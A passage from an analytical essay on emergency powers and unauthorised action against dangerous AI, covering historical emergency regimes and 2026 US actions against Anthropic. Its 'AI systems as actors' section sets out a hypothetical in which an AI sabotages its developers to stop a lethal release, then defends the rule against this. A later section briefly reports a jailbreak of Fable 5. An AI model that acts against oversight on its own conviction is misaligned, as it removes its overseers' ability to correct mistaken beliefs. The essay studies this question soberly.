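How much despair is reasonable depends on which lawful routes exist, and in late 2026 there were several. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to halt work on the most advanced AI. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reported that the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Lawmakers had also proposed bills to ban superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's institute had published its draft treaty.

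None of these had stopped anything. A bill has no legal force until it passes, and an American law, like the injunction, would not apply abroad. But politicians had proved easier to influence than Yudkowsky once expected. When the people proposing a national ban on new datacentres asked for his view, he replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect.

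Whether a slow lawful alternative counts as available depends partly on how soon the harm is expected. A lawsuit that takes three years cannot stop a system that will escape in three weeks, but it could address a danger expected in ten years. Activists who expect extinction within one to three years fall between these cases. They cannot be sure that a ban will pass in time, but they also cannot show that it won't, which was part of the difficulty for the Stop AI defendants.

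The strength of a necessity claim also depends on when the actor first knew of the danger. Someone who has predicted the catastrophe since 2022 has had four years to petition, testify and campaign. If they spent that time preparing a break-in, they cannot fairly argue that too little time remains. Someone who tried every lawful route and failed has a much better claim, as Washington's Supreme Court recognised in George Taylor's case.

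Lawful routes should also be judged together, because an actor can pursue several at once. By the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, if five independent routes each had a 10 per cent chance of success, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. The true figure would be lower because the routes are not independent: a lawsuit, a bill and a treaty are all more likely to succeed when the public is worried, and may all fail when it is not. Even so, an actor who dismisses each route as improbable has not shown that lawful action as a whole is hopeless.

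The laboratory head has options that an activist lacks. If the laboratory were one of the defendants in the November suit, it could stop opposing an injunction that also bound its rivals. Within days, it could also show its evidence to the competitor and both governments, or publish a warning. Washington's export controls on two Anthropic models in June showed that a government can act against particular systems without new legislation. If the laboratory head did all this and both governments looked at the evidence and declined to act, the premise would be nearly satisfied in practice, but the laboratory would then be overruling the governments' decision.

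### AI systems as actors

An AI system that discovered a dangerous rival might reason in the same way, and could act within seconds. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) prohibits Anthropic's own models from taking such action. It describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from Claude, its general-access AI model, and Anthropic uses it in training. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put safety before its own ethical judgement. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of development.

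Claude may refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong and say why. But it should not deceive its developers, sabotage their work or escape their control, even if it is convinced that doing so would be right. Under this rule, the override premise therefore does not hold for one kind of actor, whether or not the other four premises are true.

Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect, so a current model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without detecting them. Its confidence would then not show whether it was right, and people cannot yet inspect a model well enough to tell. Human oversight gives them a chance to find and correct the error.

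The number of conversations makes this reason stronger. If a model holds 100 million conversations a day and wrongly detects an emergency in one out of every 10 million, an emergency exception would lead to ten unauthorised acts a day. Some false alarms would be deliberate, because anyone who wanted the model to attack a company could invent evidence that the company was about to destroy the world. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so asking a second copy to check would provide little protection.

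The rule is hardest to defend when the model is right and the danger comes from its overseers. Suppose Claude learns that its developer is about to release a system that will kill everyone. It warns the staff, who do not believe it, and refuses to help, but they go ahead anyway. If only sabotage could still stop the release, the rule requires Claude to let everyone die in order to preserve human oversight, even though that oversight would end too. A human engineer in the same position would surely be permitted to shut the system down, and it is not obvious why a better-informed machine should have less freedom.

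Anthropic accepts that its priority on safety could lead to worse outcomes when breaking the rule against unauthorised action would be good. The best defence of the rule is that nobody can write an exception that applies only when the model is right. An exception for when the model is certain would also apply when it is certain but wrong, and the rule is meant to prevent disasters such as a powerful AI escaping human control because of a mistaken belief. The engineer's case is different mainly because other people can question, stop or punish one engineer, and because there aren't thousands of copies of that engineer making the same decision at once.

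This defence depends on people currently being unable to check a model's values and reasoning reliably, so it should weaken if they learn to do so. The constitution allows for that by tying the priority to the present phase of development. But Anthropic decides when to revise the constitution, and it has an interest in that decision because it is competing to build advanced AI.

The rule on oversight also does little to restrain the humans in charge. If the laboratory head ordered Claude to break into the competitor's network, obeying would not undermine the laboratory's control of Claude. Claude would instead have to refuse on ethical grounds or under the constitution's separate firm rules, which forbid helping with seriously damaging cyberattacks. The head could then turn to a model trained under different rules.

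## What emergency powers have done in practice

The effectiveness premise requires that an unauthorised act do no harm comparable to the harm it prevents. Companies and AI systems have almost no record to check this against, but governments have used emergency powers for about 2,500 years. Most of those governments had a legal basis for acting, so their record is a lenient test of the premise. Someone who acts without authorisation starts with fewer limits.

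### Rome

The Roman Republic divided power among elected magistrates who mostly did not answer to one another, which made it hard to respond quickly to an invasion. In a crisis the Senate could advise the two consuls, who headed the government, to appoint a dictator, and one consul then named somebody other than himself. The dictator could give orders to the other magistrates, but only for a stated task, such as fighting a war or holding an election, and traditionally for no more than six months. According to the historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, Rome had about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, and no dictator seized control of the state.

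Devereaux argues that dictators lacked the means to keep power. A dictator could not make laws on his own, and the other magistrates stayed in office. To keep power, he would have needed his soldiers, who were citizens, to help abolish their own voting assemblies. He also had a political reason to finish early, because giving up power quickly earned him a reputation for public spirit.

Historians disagree about how much the six-month limit on Roman dictatorships mattered. Vervaet (2018), in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, treats six months as the traditional maximum. Mark Wilson, whose book is reviewed in *Dictator* (2022), thinks the limit probably fell out of use early because the first dictators set an example of resigning as soon as the task was done. Some dictators stayed longer than six months, but only one of the 66 on record tried to outstay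 his mandate. If Wilson is right, the custom of resigning when the task was done restrained dictators for centuries, and the six-month limit had little to do with it.

The Romans appointed no dictators for more than a century after 202 BC. In 82 BC the general Sulla took Rome with his own army, and his troops killed thousands of his opponents. He had an official propose a law making him dictator in order to reform the constitution, although the official had no power to do this. Sulla eventually resigned. Julius Caesar, who held the title several times from 49 BC, had himself made dictator without a time limit two months before his assassination. Devereaux regards this as a new office under an old name, and the difference in how the men were appointed supports him. But the old name helped both men because earlier dictators had behaved well.

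### Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution allowed the president to restore public order by decree, use the army and suspend seven basic rights. The Reichstag (parliament) could cancel any decree. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than 130 times before he died in 1925, partly against armed uprisings and partly to manage the economy. The republic survived those years, so a defender of emergency powers could count Ebert's use of the article as a success. It also made decrees a familiar way to deal with matters that parliament found difficult.

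The Reichstag's power to cancel emergency decrees failed as a check in July 1930. The Reichstag rejected the government's budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg issued it by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, he dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version. The Nazi Party went from 12 seats to 107 in the election that followed. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees.

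On 28 February 1933, the day after an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree that Hitler's cabinet had prepared. It suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, along with protection from arbitrary arrest, "until further notice". The police arrested thousands of Communists. In March the Reichstag, without its Communist members, let the cabinet make laws alone. The decree stayed in force until Germany's defeat in 1945.

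Article 48 was only one cause of this result. Germany was in a depression, and from July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held a majority of seats, so any constitution would have been hard to operate. But because the president could govern by decree, the other parties had less reason to agree on a government while they still had the votes to form one.

### India

On 25 June 1975, President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed declared an emergency on the advice of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, citing "internal disturbance". Thirteen days earlier, a court had found Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and barred her from elected office for six years. Her cabinet learned of the emergency the next morning.

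During India's 1975–77 emergency, the government censored the press and jailed more than 100,000 people without trial. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that detainees could not seek habeas corpus. Parliament postponed the election due that year and limited the courts' power to review emergency declarations. The government sterilised about eight million people in the year to March 1977, often under coercion.

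Gandhi then called an election, lost it along with her own seat, and ended the emergency. Historians dispute why she called the election. She may have expected to win, and censorship would have kept a lot of bad news from her. Voters were able to end the emergency only because Gandhi, who held the power, let them vote.

Voters do not always punish a government for restricting rights. In 2021 Poland declared a state of emergency along its border with Belarus to keep migrants out. Charasz and Menon, in *The Electoral Consequences of the 2021 State of Emergency*, compared how voting changed between 2019 and 2023 on either side of the restricted zone's boundary. They found no evidence that residents had turned against the governing party over the loss of their liberties. The Polish restrictions were much milder than India's and affected far fewer people.

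### Egypt

Egypt's president Anwar Sadat lifted a long-running state of emergency in 1980. In October 1981 Islamist soldiers assassinated him, and the acting president declared a new state of emergency the same day. It allowed the authorities to detain people without charge, censor newspapers and send defendants to special courts whose rulings they could not appeal. Parliament, which President Hosni Mubarak's party dominated, renewed the emergency repeatedly for as long as he ruled. It expired in May 2012, more than a year after an uprising removed him.

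The danger was sometimes real, as when militants killed 62 people at Luxor in 1997. But by then Egypt's state of emergency was 16 years old, and parliament had had ample time to write an ordinary counter-terrorism law.

Egypt's 2014 constitution limited a state of emergency to three months, renewable once. After bombers attacked two churches in April 2017, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared an emergency and parliament renewed it. Each time the limit approached, the government let the emergency lapse briefly and then declared another. This continued until October 2021. Within days, parliament gave the president some similar powers under counter-terrorism law.

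Hungary's government kept emergency powers in force by citing new crises. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a five-country comparison describes overlapping emergencies there from 2015 onwards, first over migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine. The powers often had nothing to do with the crisis the government cited.

### France

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a law from the Algerian war. Police could search homes without a judge's warrant, the interior minister could confine people to their homes, and officials could ban demonstrations. The police carried out more than 4,000 searches. The minister also put climate activists under house arrest before a United Nations conference in Paris, although nobody suspected them of terrorism.

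President Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that France's state of emergency would end that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency instead. Parliament extended it six times in total.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, just after parliament had put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Police now needed a judge's approval for a search, and a person under restrictions could move around their town. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021. Requiring a judge's approval was an improvement, but the government could now use the powers without showing that there was an emergency.

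### Whether emergencies cause democratic decline

Cases like these are remembered partly because they went badly, so they cannot show how often emergencies go badly. Lührmann and Rooney ran the first statistical test in *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), which covered 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 per cent. These are relative increases, so if a democracy's ordinary risk of decline were 2 per cent, its risk under a state of emergency would be about 3.2 per cent on the first estimate and 3.5 per cent on the second.

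The two researchers describe their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used countries' democracy ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Sweden, which draws on more than 3,000 experts. The ratings contained 54 cases of substantial democratic decline or breakdown, which the researchers compared with records of declared emergencies, allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

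It is harder to allow for a leader's intentions. Someone who already wants to seize power has more reason to declare an emergency, and might damage democracy just as much without one. Suppose that 20 of 100 democracies have such a leader. Half of those 20 decline, with or without an emergency, and so do a tenth of the other 80. The emergencies in this example have no effect at all:

| | Decline with an emergency | Decline without one |
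|---|---|---|
| Leaders who want to seize power | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Other leaders | 1 of 10 | 7 of 70 |
| All democracies | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |

Democratic decline is twice as common under an emergency, a larger gap than Lührmann and Rooney found, only because ambitious leaders declare more emergencies. A crisis can also distort the comparison. After the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the government declared an emergency and jailed more than 40,000 people under it, but a country where soldiers attempt a coup is in danger with or without an emergency. The title of the 2019 paper reflects this problem. The paper compares an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse.

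One way around this problem is to look at natural disasters, because leaders can't choose when they happen. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018. States of emergency declared over domestic man-made events were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. This suggests that emergency powers alone are not enough to cause a decline, and that much of the overall association comes from politics. It doesn't prove this, because an emergency after a flood may also be shorter and more local than one after a riot.

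Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, examined cause and effect more carefully, comparing countries that entered any of 135 armed conflicts since 1948 with countries that stayed at peace over the same years. The countries that went to war had not been getting less democratic beforehand. V-Dem's measure of their democracy fell by about 3 per cent at the start of the conflict, and after ten years it was 13 per cent below the comparison group's, although the median conflict lasted only three years. The decline came through censorship, purges of judges and suspended constitutions, and it did not make victory more likely.

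This is good evidence that leaders use a crisis to do things the crisis does not require. But it measures the effect of war, of which emergency powers are only one part. The decline also appeared only in some settings, such as civil wars and wars the government won.

Emergency powers might encourage leaders to create emergencies. Rooney's *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* examined 147 constitutions of democracies since 1816 and concluded that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to provoke conflict. To separate cause from effect, Rooney used the level of detail in a country's constitution to predict the strength of its emergency powers. This method works only if detailed constitutions have no other connection with conflict, which is hard to establish. If the finding is right, it is a reason to consider who contributed to an emergency, as courts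 do under California's necessity defence.

### How governments use the powers

About 90 per cent of constitutions provide for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of a book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. Another chapter, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), counts at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

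Most governments seem to follow their constitutions when they declare an emergency. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13 per cent, as unconstitutional. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps only because a stricter procedure gives a government more rules to break.

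The pattern reversed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and linked them to a stronger rule of law as well as to more permissive emergency provisions. One reason may be that governments with few legal limits are less likely to break them. In New Zealand, for example, the High Court ruled in August 2020 that the lockdown order to stay at home had been necessary and proportionate, but had lacked a legal basis for its first nine days. A count of unlawful acts is therefore a poor guide to how badly governments behaved.

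Bjørnskov and Voigt's evidence on motive is more worrying. *This time is different?* found that the main predictor of whether a government declared an emergency in the first wave of COVID-19 was how much power it would gain by doing so, and that the severity of the epidemic made no difference. A sensible government might have acted early in 2020 before it had many cases, which would weaken the link with severity but would not explain why the available power mattered so much.

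### The COVID-19 pandemic

V-Dem tracked governments' responses to the pandemic as it happened. Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) judged 48 countries to be at high risk of democratic decline and another 34 at medium risk. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) scored the responses of 144 governments up to June 2021 on seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, abusive enforcement, limits on the legislature, restrictions on the media and measures without a time limit.

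| Violations of democratic standards | April to June 2020 | April to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 countries | 34 countries |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

Only 13 countries avoided violations throughout, and 68 per cent placed major limits on the media at some point. But most governments improved within a year, and Kolvani and colleagues concluded that the worst fears for democracy had not come true. They also warned that many measures still had no end date. Some of the improvement may have occurred only because governments had fewer restrictions in force by then.

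Courts helped limit emergency powers in several countries. Lesotho's prime minister dissolved parliament in March 2020, and the High Court restored it the next month. In Malawi, judges blocked a national lockdown because it had bypassed the legislature. But in El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against arbitrary detention, and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges responsible. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that some courts also forced governments to withdraw useful quarantine and testing rules.

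Many emergencies ended when they were supposed to. New Zealand's national state of emergency lasted seven weeks, although other pandemic powers continued longer. Finland stopped using its Emergency Powers Act after three months, and most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, as the act provided. Governments around the world postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. Every democracy that postponed an election in the first eight months of 2020 also agreed on a new date.

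States that formally suspended some of their human rights treaty obligations did not generally use the suspension as cover for abuse. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that giving formal notice of a suspension helped to restrain abuse where democracy was stable, but not reliably where it was already in decline. Studies disagree on whether the pandemic made existing democratic declines worse. The review *COVID-19 and democracy* lists El Salvador, Hungary and India among the countries where researchers think it did, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia among those where they think it did not.

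Violations of democratic standards during the pandemic do not appear to have saved lives. In *Worth the Sacrifice?*, Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues found no relationship between these violations and COVID-19 death rates. Governments that commit fewer violations may also report deaths more honestly, but that bias would make violations look more effective than they were, so correcting for it would not strengthen the case for them. The finding is not evidence against lockdowns in general, because a proportionate, time-limited lockdown did not count as a violation.

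### Kemp's stomp reflex

Luke Kemp, who wrote *Democratising Risk* with Cremer, argues in the BBC article *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) that governments overreact to crises in a predictable way, with leaders strengthening those at the top and restricting everyone else. Leaders expect the public to panic, though research on disasters finds that mass panic is rare and that people mostly help one another. Kemp thinks the elite is more prone to panic than the public. Technology companies and intelligence agencies benefit from the surveillance that follows, so it continues whether or not it works.

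Kemp cites a study of natural disasters as evidence that emergency powers tend to serve governments more than they save lives. In the study, which covered up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, even after adjusting for the number of people affected. This association came mainly from powers to suspend basic rights. But whether the government had declared an emergency made no significant difference, so the deaths are hard to attribute to the use of emergency powers. Countries with constitutions that grant more emergency power may be badly governed in other ways.

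Kemp also cites a ranking of 20 kinds of COVID-19 measure by effectiveness. Surveillance, police and army interventions, and activating an emergency response were all among the bottom seven. This evidence is only suggestive, because governments used many measures at once, and enforcement may have helped the more effective ones work.

His favourable example is Taiwan, which had recorded only ten deaths when he wrote. Officials noticed an early warning on an online forum and worked with volunteer programmers to show which pharmacies had masks. This supports his claim that an open government can act fast. But Taiwan's success also involved surveillance, as the government used mobile phone signals to check that people stayed in quarantine.

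Kemp accepts that lockdowns saved millions of lives, and wants governments to adopt such measures democratically, for example through a rapid-response citizens' jury. Kemp's thesis is most convincing as an account of what leaders are tempted to do, but it is too simple as a prediction of what happens next. Most pandemic violations eased, Peltz found no link between natural-disaster emergencies and democratic decline, and for three centuries Roman dictators gave up their powers. Peltz also found abuse less likely where there was an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

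### From war, terrorism and disease to AI

None of these emergencies involved a threat of human extinction, and nearly all followed an event that people had seen. The studies also mostly measure what emergencies did to rights and elections, and seldom what they prevented. Someone who is right that an AI system will kill everyone could accept every finding and still act, since survival matters far more than a 13 per cent fall in a democracy index. The findings matter more when the alarm is false, as most were in the earlier example of a test for dangerous systems. A government that declared an emergency after each of those alarms would usually risk the political damage with no real danger to avert.

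An escaped AI system that spreads between datacentres can reasonably be compared to a disease. Officials could count the affected machines, and closing datacentres would inconvenience so many people that a government would be under pressure to reopen them. Judging by the pandemic, most governments would probably do so. The comparison fails if the system hides, because nobody could then tell when the outbreak was over.

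Terrorism resembles the longer-term AI problem more closely. If anyone with enough chips could train a dangerous system, no government could announce that the threat had passed. Monitoring researchers and chip owners would also directly affect few voters, as was true of the searches in France and the restrictions on the Polish border, and such powers are probably the most likely to become permanent. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by expanding the state's repressive apparatus and damaging its politics, and less through emergency powers themselves. If AI follows the same course, a new security agency could do more lasting harm than a declared emergency.

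Evidence from past wars is mixed on whether a confrontation between states over AI would weaken democracy. Benmelech and Monteiro found no democratic decline after wars between states, which is mildly reassuring, but all but about 30 of their 135 conflicts were civil wars. They did find a decline after internal conflicts, and a government that treated domestic critics of its AI programme as a rival's helpers would be creating an internal enemy.

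The past may also be too reassuring because earlier rulers needed many people to carry out their orders. Roman dictators depended on citizen soldiers, and when South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, hesitation within the security forces helped to defeat it. A government or company that could give this work to AI systems would need far fewer people. Whether those systems hesitated would depend largely on how their developers had trained them.

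## Emergency and national-security powers used on AI

In 2026 the US government used or threatened to use three security powers against one AI company, Anthropic. Officials cited cyberattacks and military needs rather than the risk of extinction, but the episodes show how quickly a government can act against an AI developer and how little evidence it may have to produce.

### The export-control order of June 2026

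In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test such models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order specified that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

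On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

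The government's account came mostly from people speaking to the press. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the version given by David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model to get past its safeguards) that made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the order was a reluctant last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

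Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first asked it to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Another told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

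On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and fix them, and to contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

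By then Anthropic had tested the findings. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report by Amazon researchers in which Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refuses more harmless requests. The company had an obvious interest in these results, but the government has not published any evidence against them.

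### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

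Both grounds had gaps. The military-intelligence regulation applies to named countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national, a scope that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. It was also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had published three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote access to software as outside its control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the department's control to such access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

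Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from the Commerce Department's own rules. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version people write and read, counts as an export, but giving them object code, the version a computer runs, does not, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source from it. The department could argue that rivals can copy a model by asking it millions of questions and training another on the answers. But this reconstruction is also slow and imperfect, and a Fable user sees even less of the model than someone with object code sees of a program.

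A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, before the courts had decided the case. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a customer has to show that the department exceeded its powers altogether.

### A decision without a standard

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal basis plausible. He mainly criticised the order as "standardless", because the government had not said what a model must be able to do, or how serious a jailbreak must be, before it would step in. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, was already in a public feud with Anthropic and celebrated the order, which made it harder to rule out a grudge as the motive.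 Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write the rules.

The government could have drafted a standard without much difficulty. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a temporary control defined by technical thresholds, so that every developer would know whether the control applied to it. After the order, Anthropic and its partners proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. Developers have an interest in scoring jailbreaks of their own models leniently,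 so the government would need to set the scale or at least check it.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee. He testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said that an "is informed" letter does not require such a review. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" to limit models whose developers ignored the voluntary scheme.

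OpenAI seems to have learned that lesson already. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a voluntary scheme backed by such a threat is a licensing regime that Congress never approved, with rules that the White House finalised in August but kept secret. The centre, which is usually critical of Trump, objects to the secrecy and the lack of any check, but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

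Anthropic had taken part in government testing and could not have known which rule it was about to break. The order was legal in form but lacked the predictability that, in Yudkowsky's view, makes legal force acceptable.

### The order and the five premises

The Commerce Department claimed authority under a statute, so it did not need the emergency argument. If a court had found that it lacked that authority, the emergency argument would have been almost its only remaining defence. The argument's premises are a fair test of how strong it would have been.

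The stakes were well short of extinction, but a tool that lets anyone attack hospitals or power grids could kill many people. Withdrawing a commercial product for 18 days is mild by comparison.

Whether the action was urgent depends on the disputed facts. If the jailbreak gave the public a cyber weapon, waiting even a few days would have been dangerous, and officials were right to act on a Friday evening. If weaker models could do the same things, attackers already had the ability and waiting would have done no harm.

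The claim that this was a last resort looks weaker. Anthropic's filter dealt with the reported technique in less than three weeks, and the government could have asked for a filter while the model stayed online, or restricted access only from the countries named in its regulation. Sacks would say officials did ask, and the company began to cooperate only after it lost its product. Neither side has released a record of the calls, which would settle this.

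The order prevented misuse of Fable 5 by making it unavailable to everyone. But it left other models online that could reproduce the reported findings, and it took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it for defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases, though someone who thinks those releases are dangerous might see that as a benefit.

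As for override, Commerce did not openly break the law in Gross's sense, because it neither admitted to exceeding its powers nor asked Congress to ratify what it had done.

Like the laboratory head, Amazon believed that another company's new system was dangerous. It told the government, and the system was offline three days after its release. Amazon did not have to break into anything, and any error was easy to reverse. After June 2026, a laboratory head whose competitor is American would find it very hard to argue that no lawful act could work in three weeks. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, so the case shows that governments need to check such warnings before acting on them.

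The precedent is less useful against a system that might escape. An export order controls who may use a model, so American staff could have gone on running Fable 5 in Anthropic's datacentres. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could even lock out foreign researchers the company needs to fix the problem. The order also does not reach a competitor abroad, like the one in the original hypothetical.

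### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service describes the Act's main parts in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, and Title III lets him pay for new production. Title VII includes a power to demand information, which President Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

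On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to use the Act, a wartime power, if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted those limits removed, whereas most people who make the emergency argument want to add restrictions on AI.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, works through what the government could have demanded:

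- **Priority access.** The government could almost certainly have moved to the front of the queue for Claude as Anthropic already sold it. Officials use this power routinely.
- **Claude without the contractual limits.** The government would say that this is the same product on different terms, and the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would say that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the wording slightly favours the government, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.
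- **A retrained Claude.** Forcing Anthropic to train the safety restrictions out of the model looks much more like ordering a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. It might also violate the company's freedom of speech. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, one judge refused because Congress had not granted that power.

Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. A company that defies an order under the Act risks criminal penalties, so it would probably comply first and sue afterwards.

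The Act is much less useful for stopping AI. Ball and Frazier find no clear basis in it for making developers submit their models for testing, and think courts would be even less likely to accept the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act of 1934 as a basis. A president might try to use the allocation power to direct chips away from a dangerous project, as the government rationed copper and aluminium in the 1950s, but nobody has tested that reading. Even so, Trump said in September that the Act and other existing laws let the government rein in AI threats (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

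The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September extended it again to 11 December. In early December, Congress had not agreed on a longer renewal. The stopgap passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Those votes are weak evidence of support for the Act, because members could not vote against extending it without also voting against funding the government.

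### The supply-chain designation

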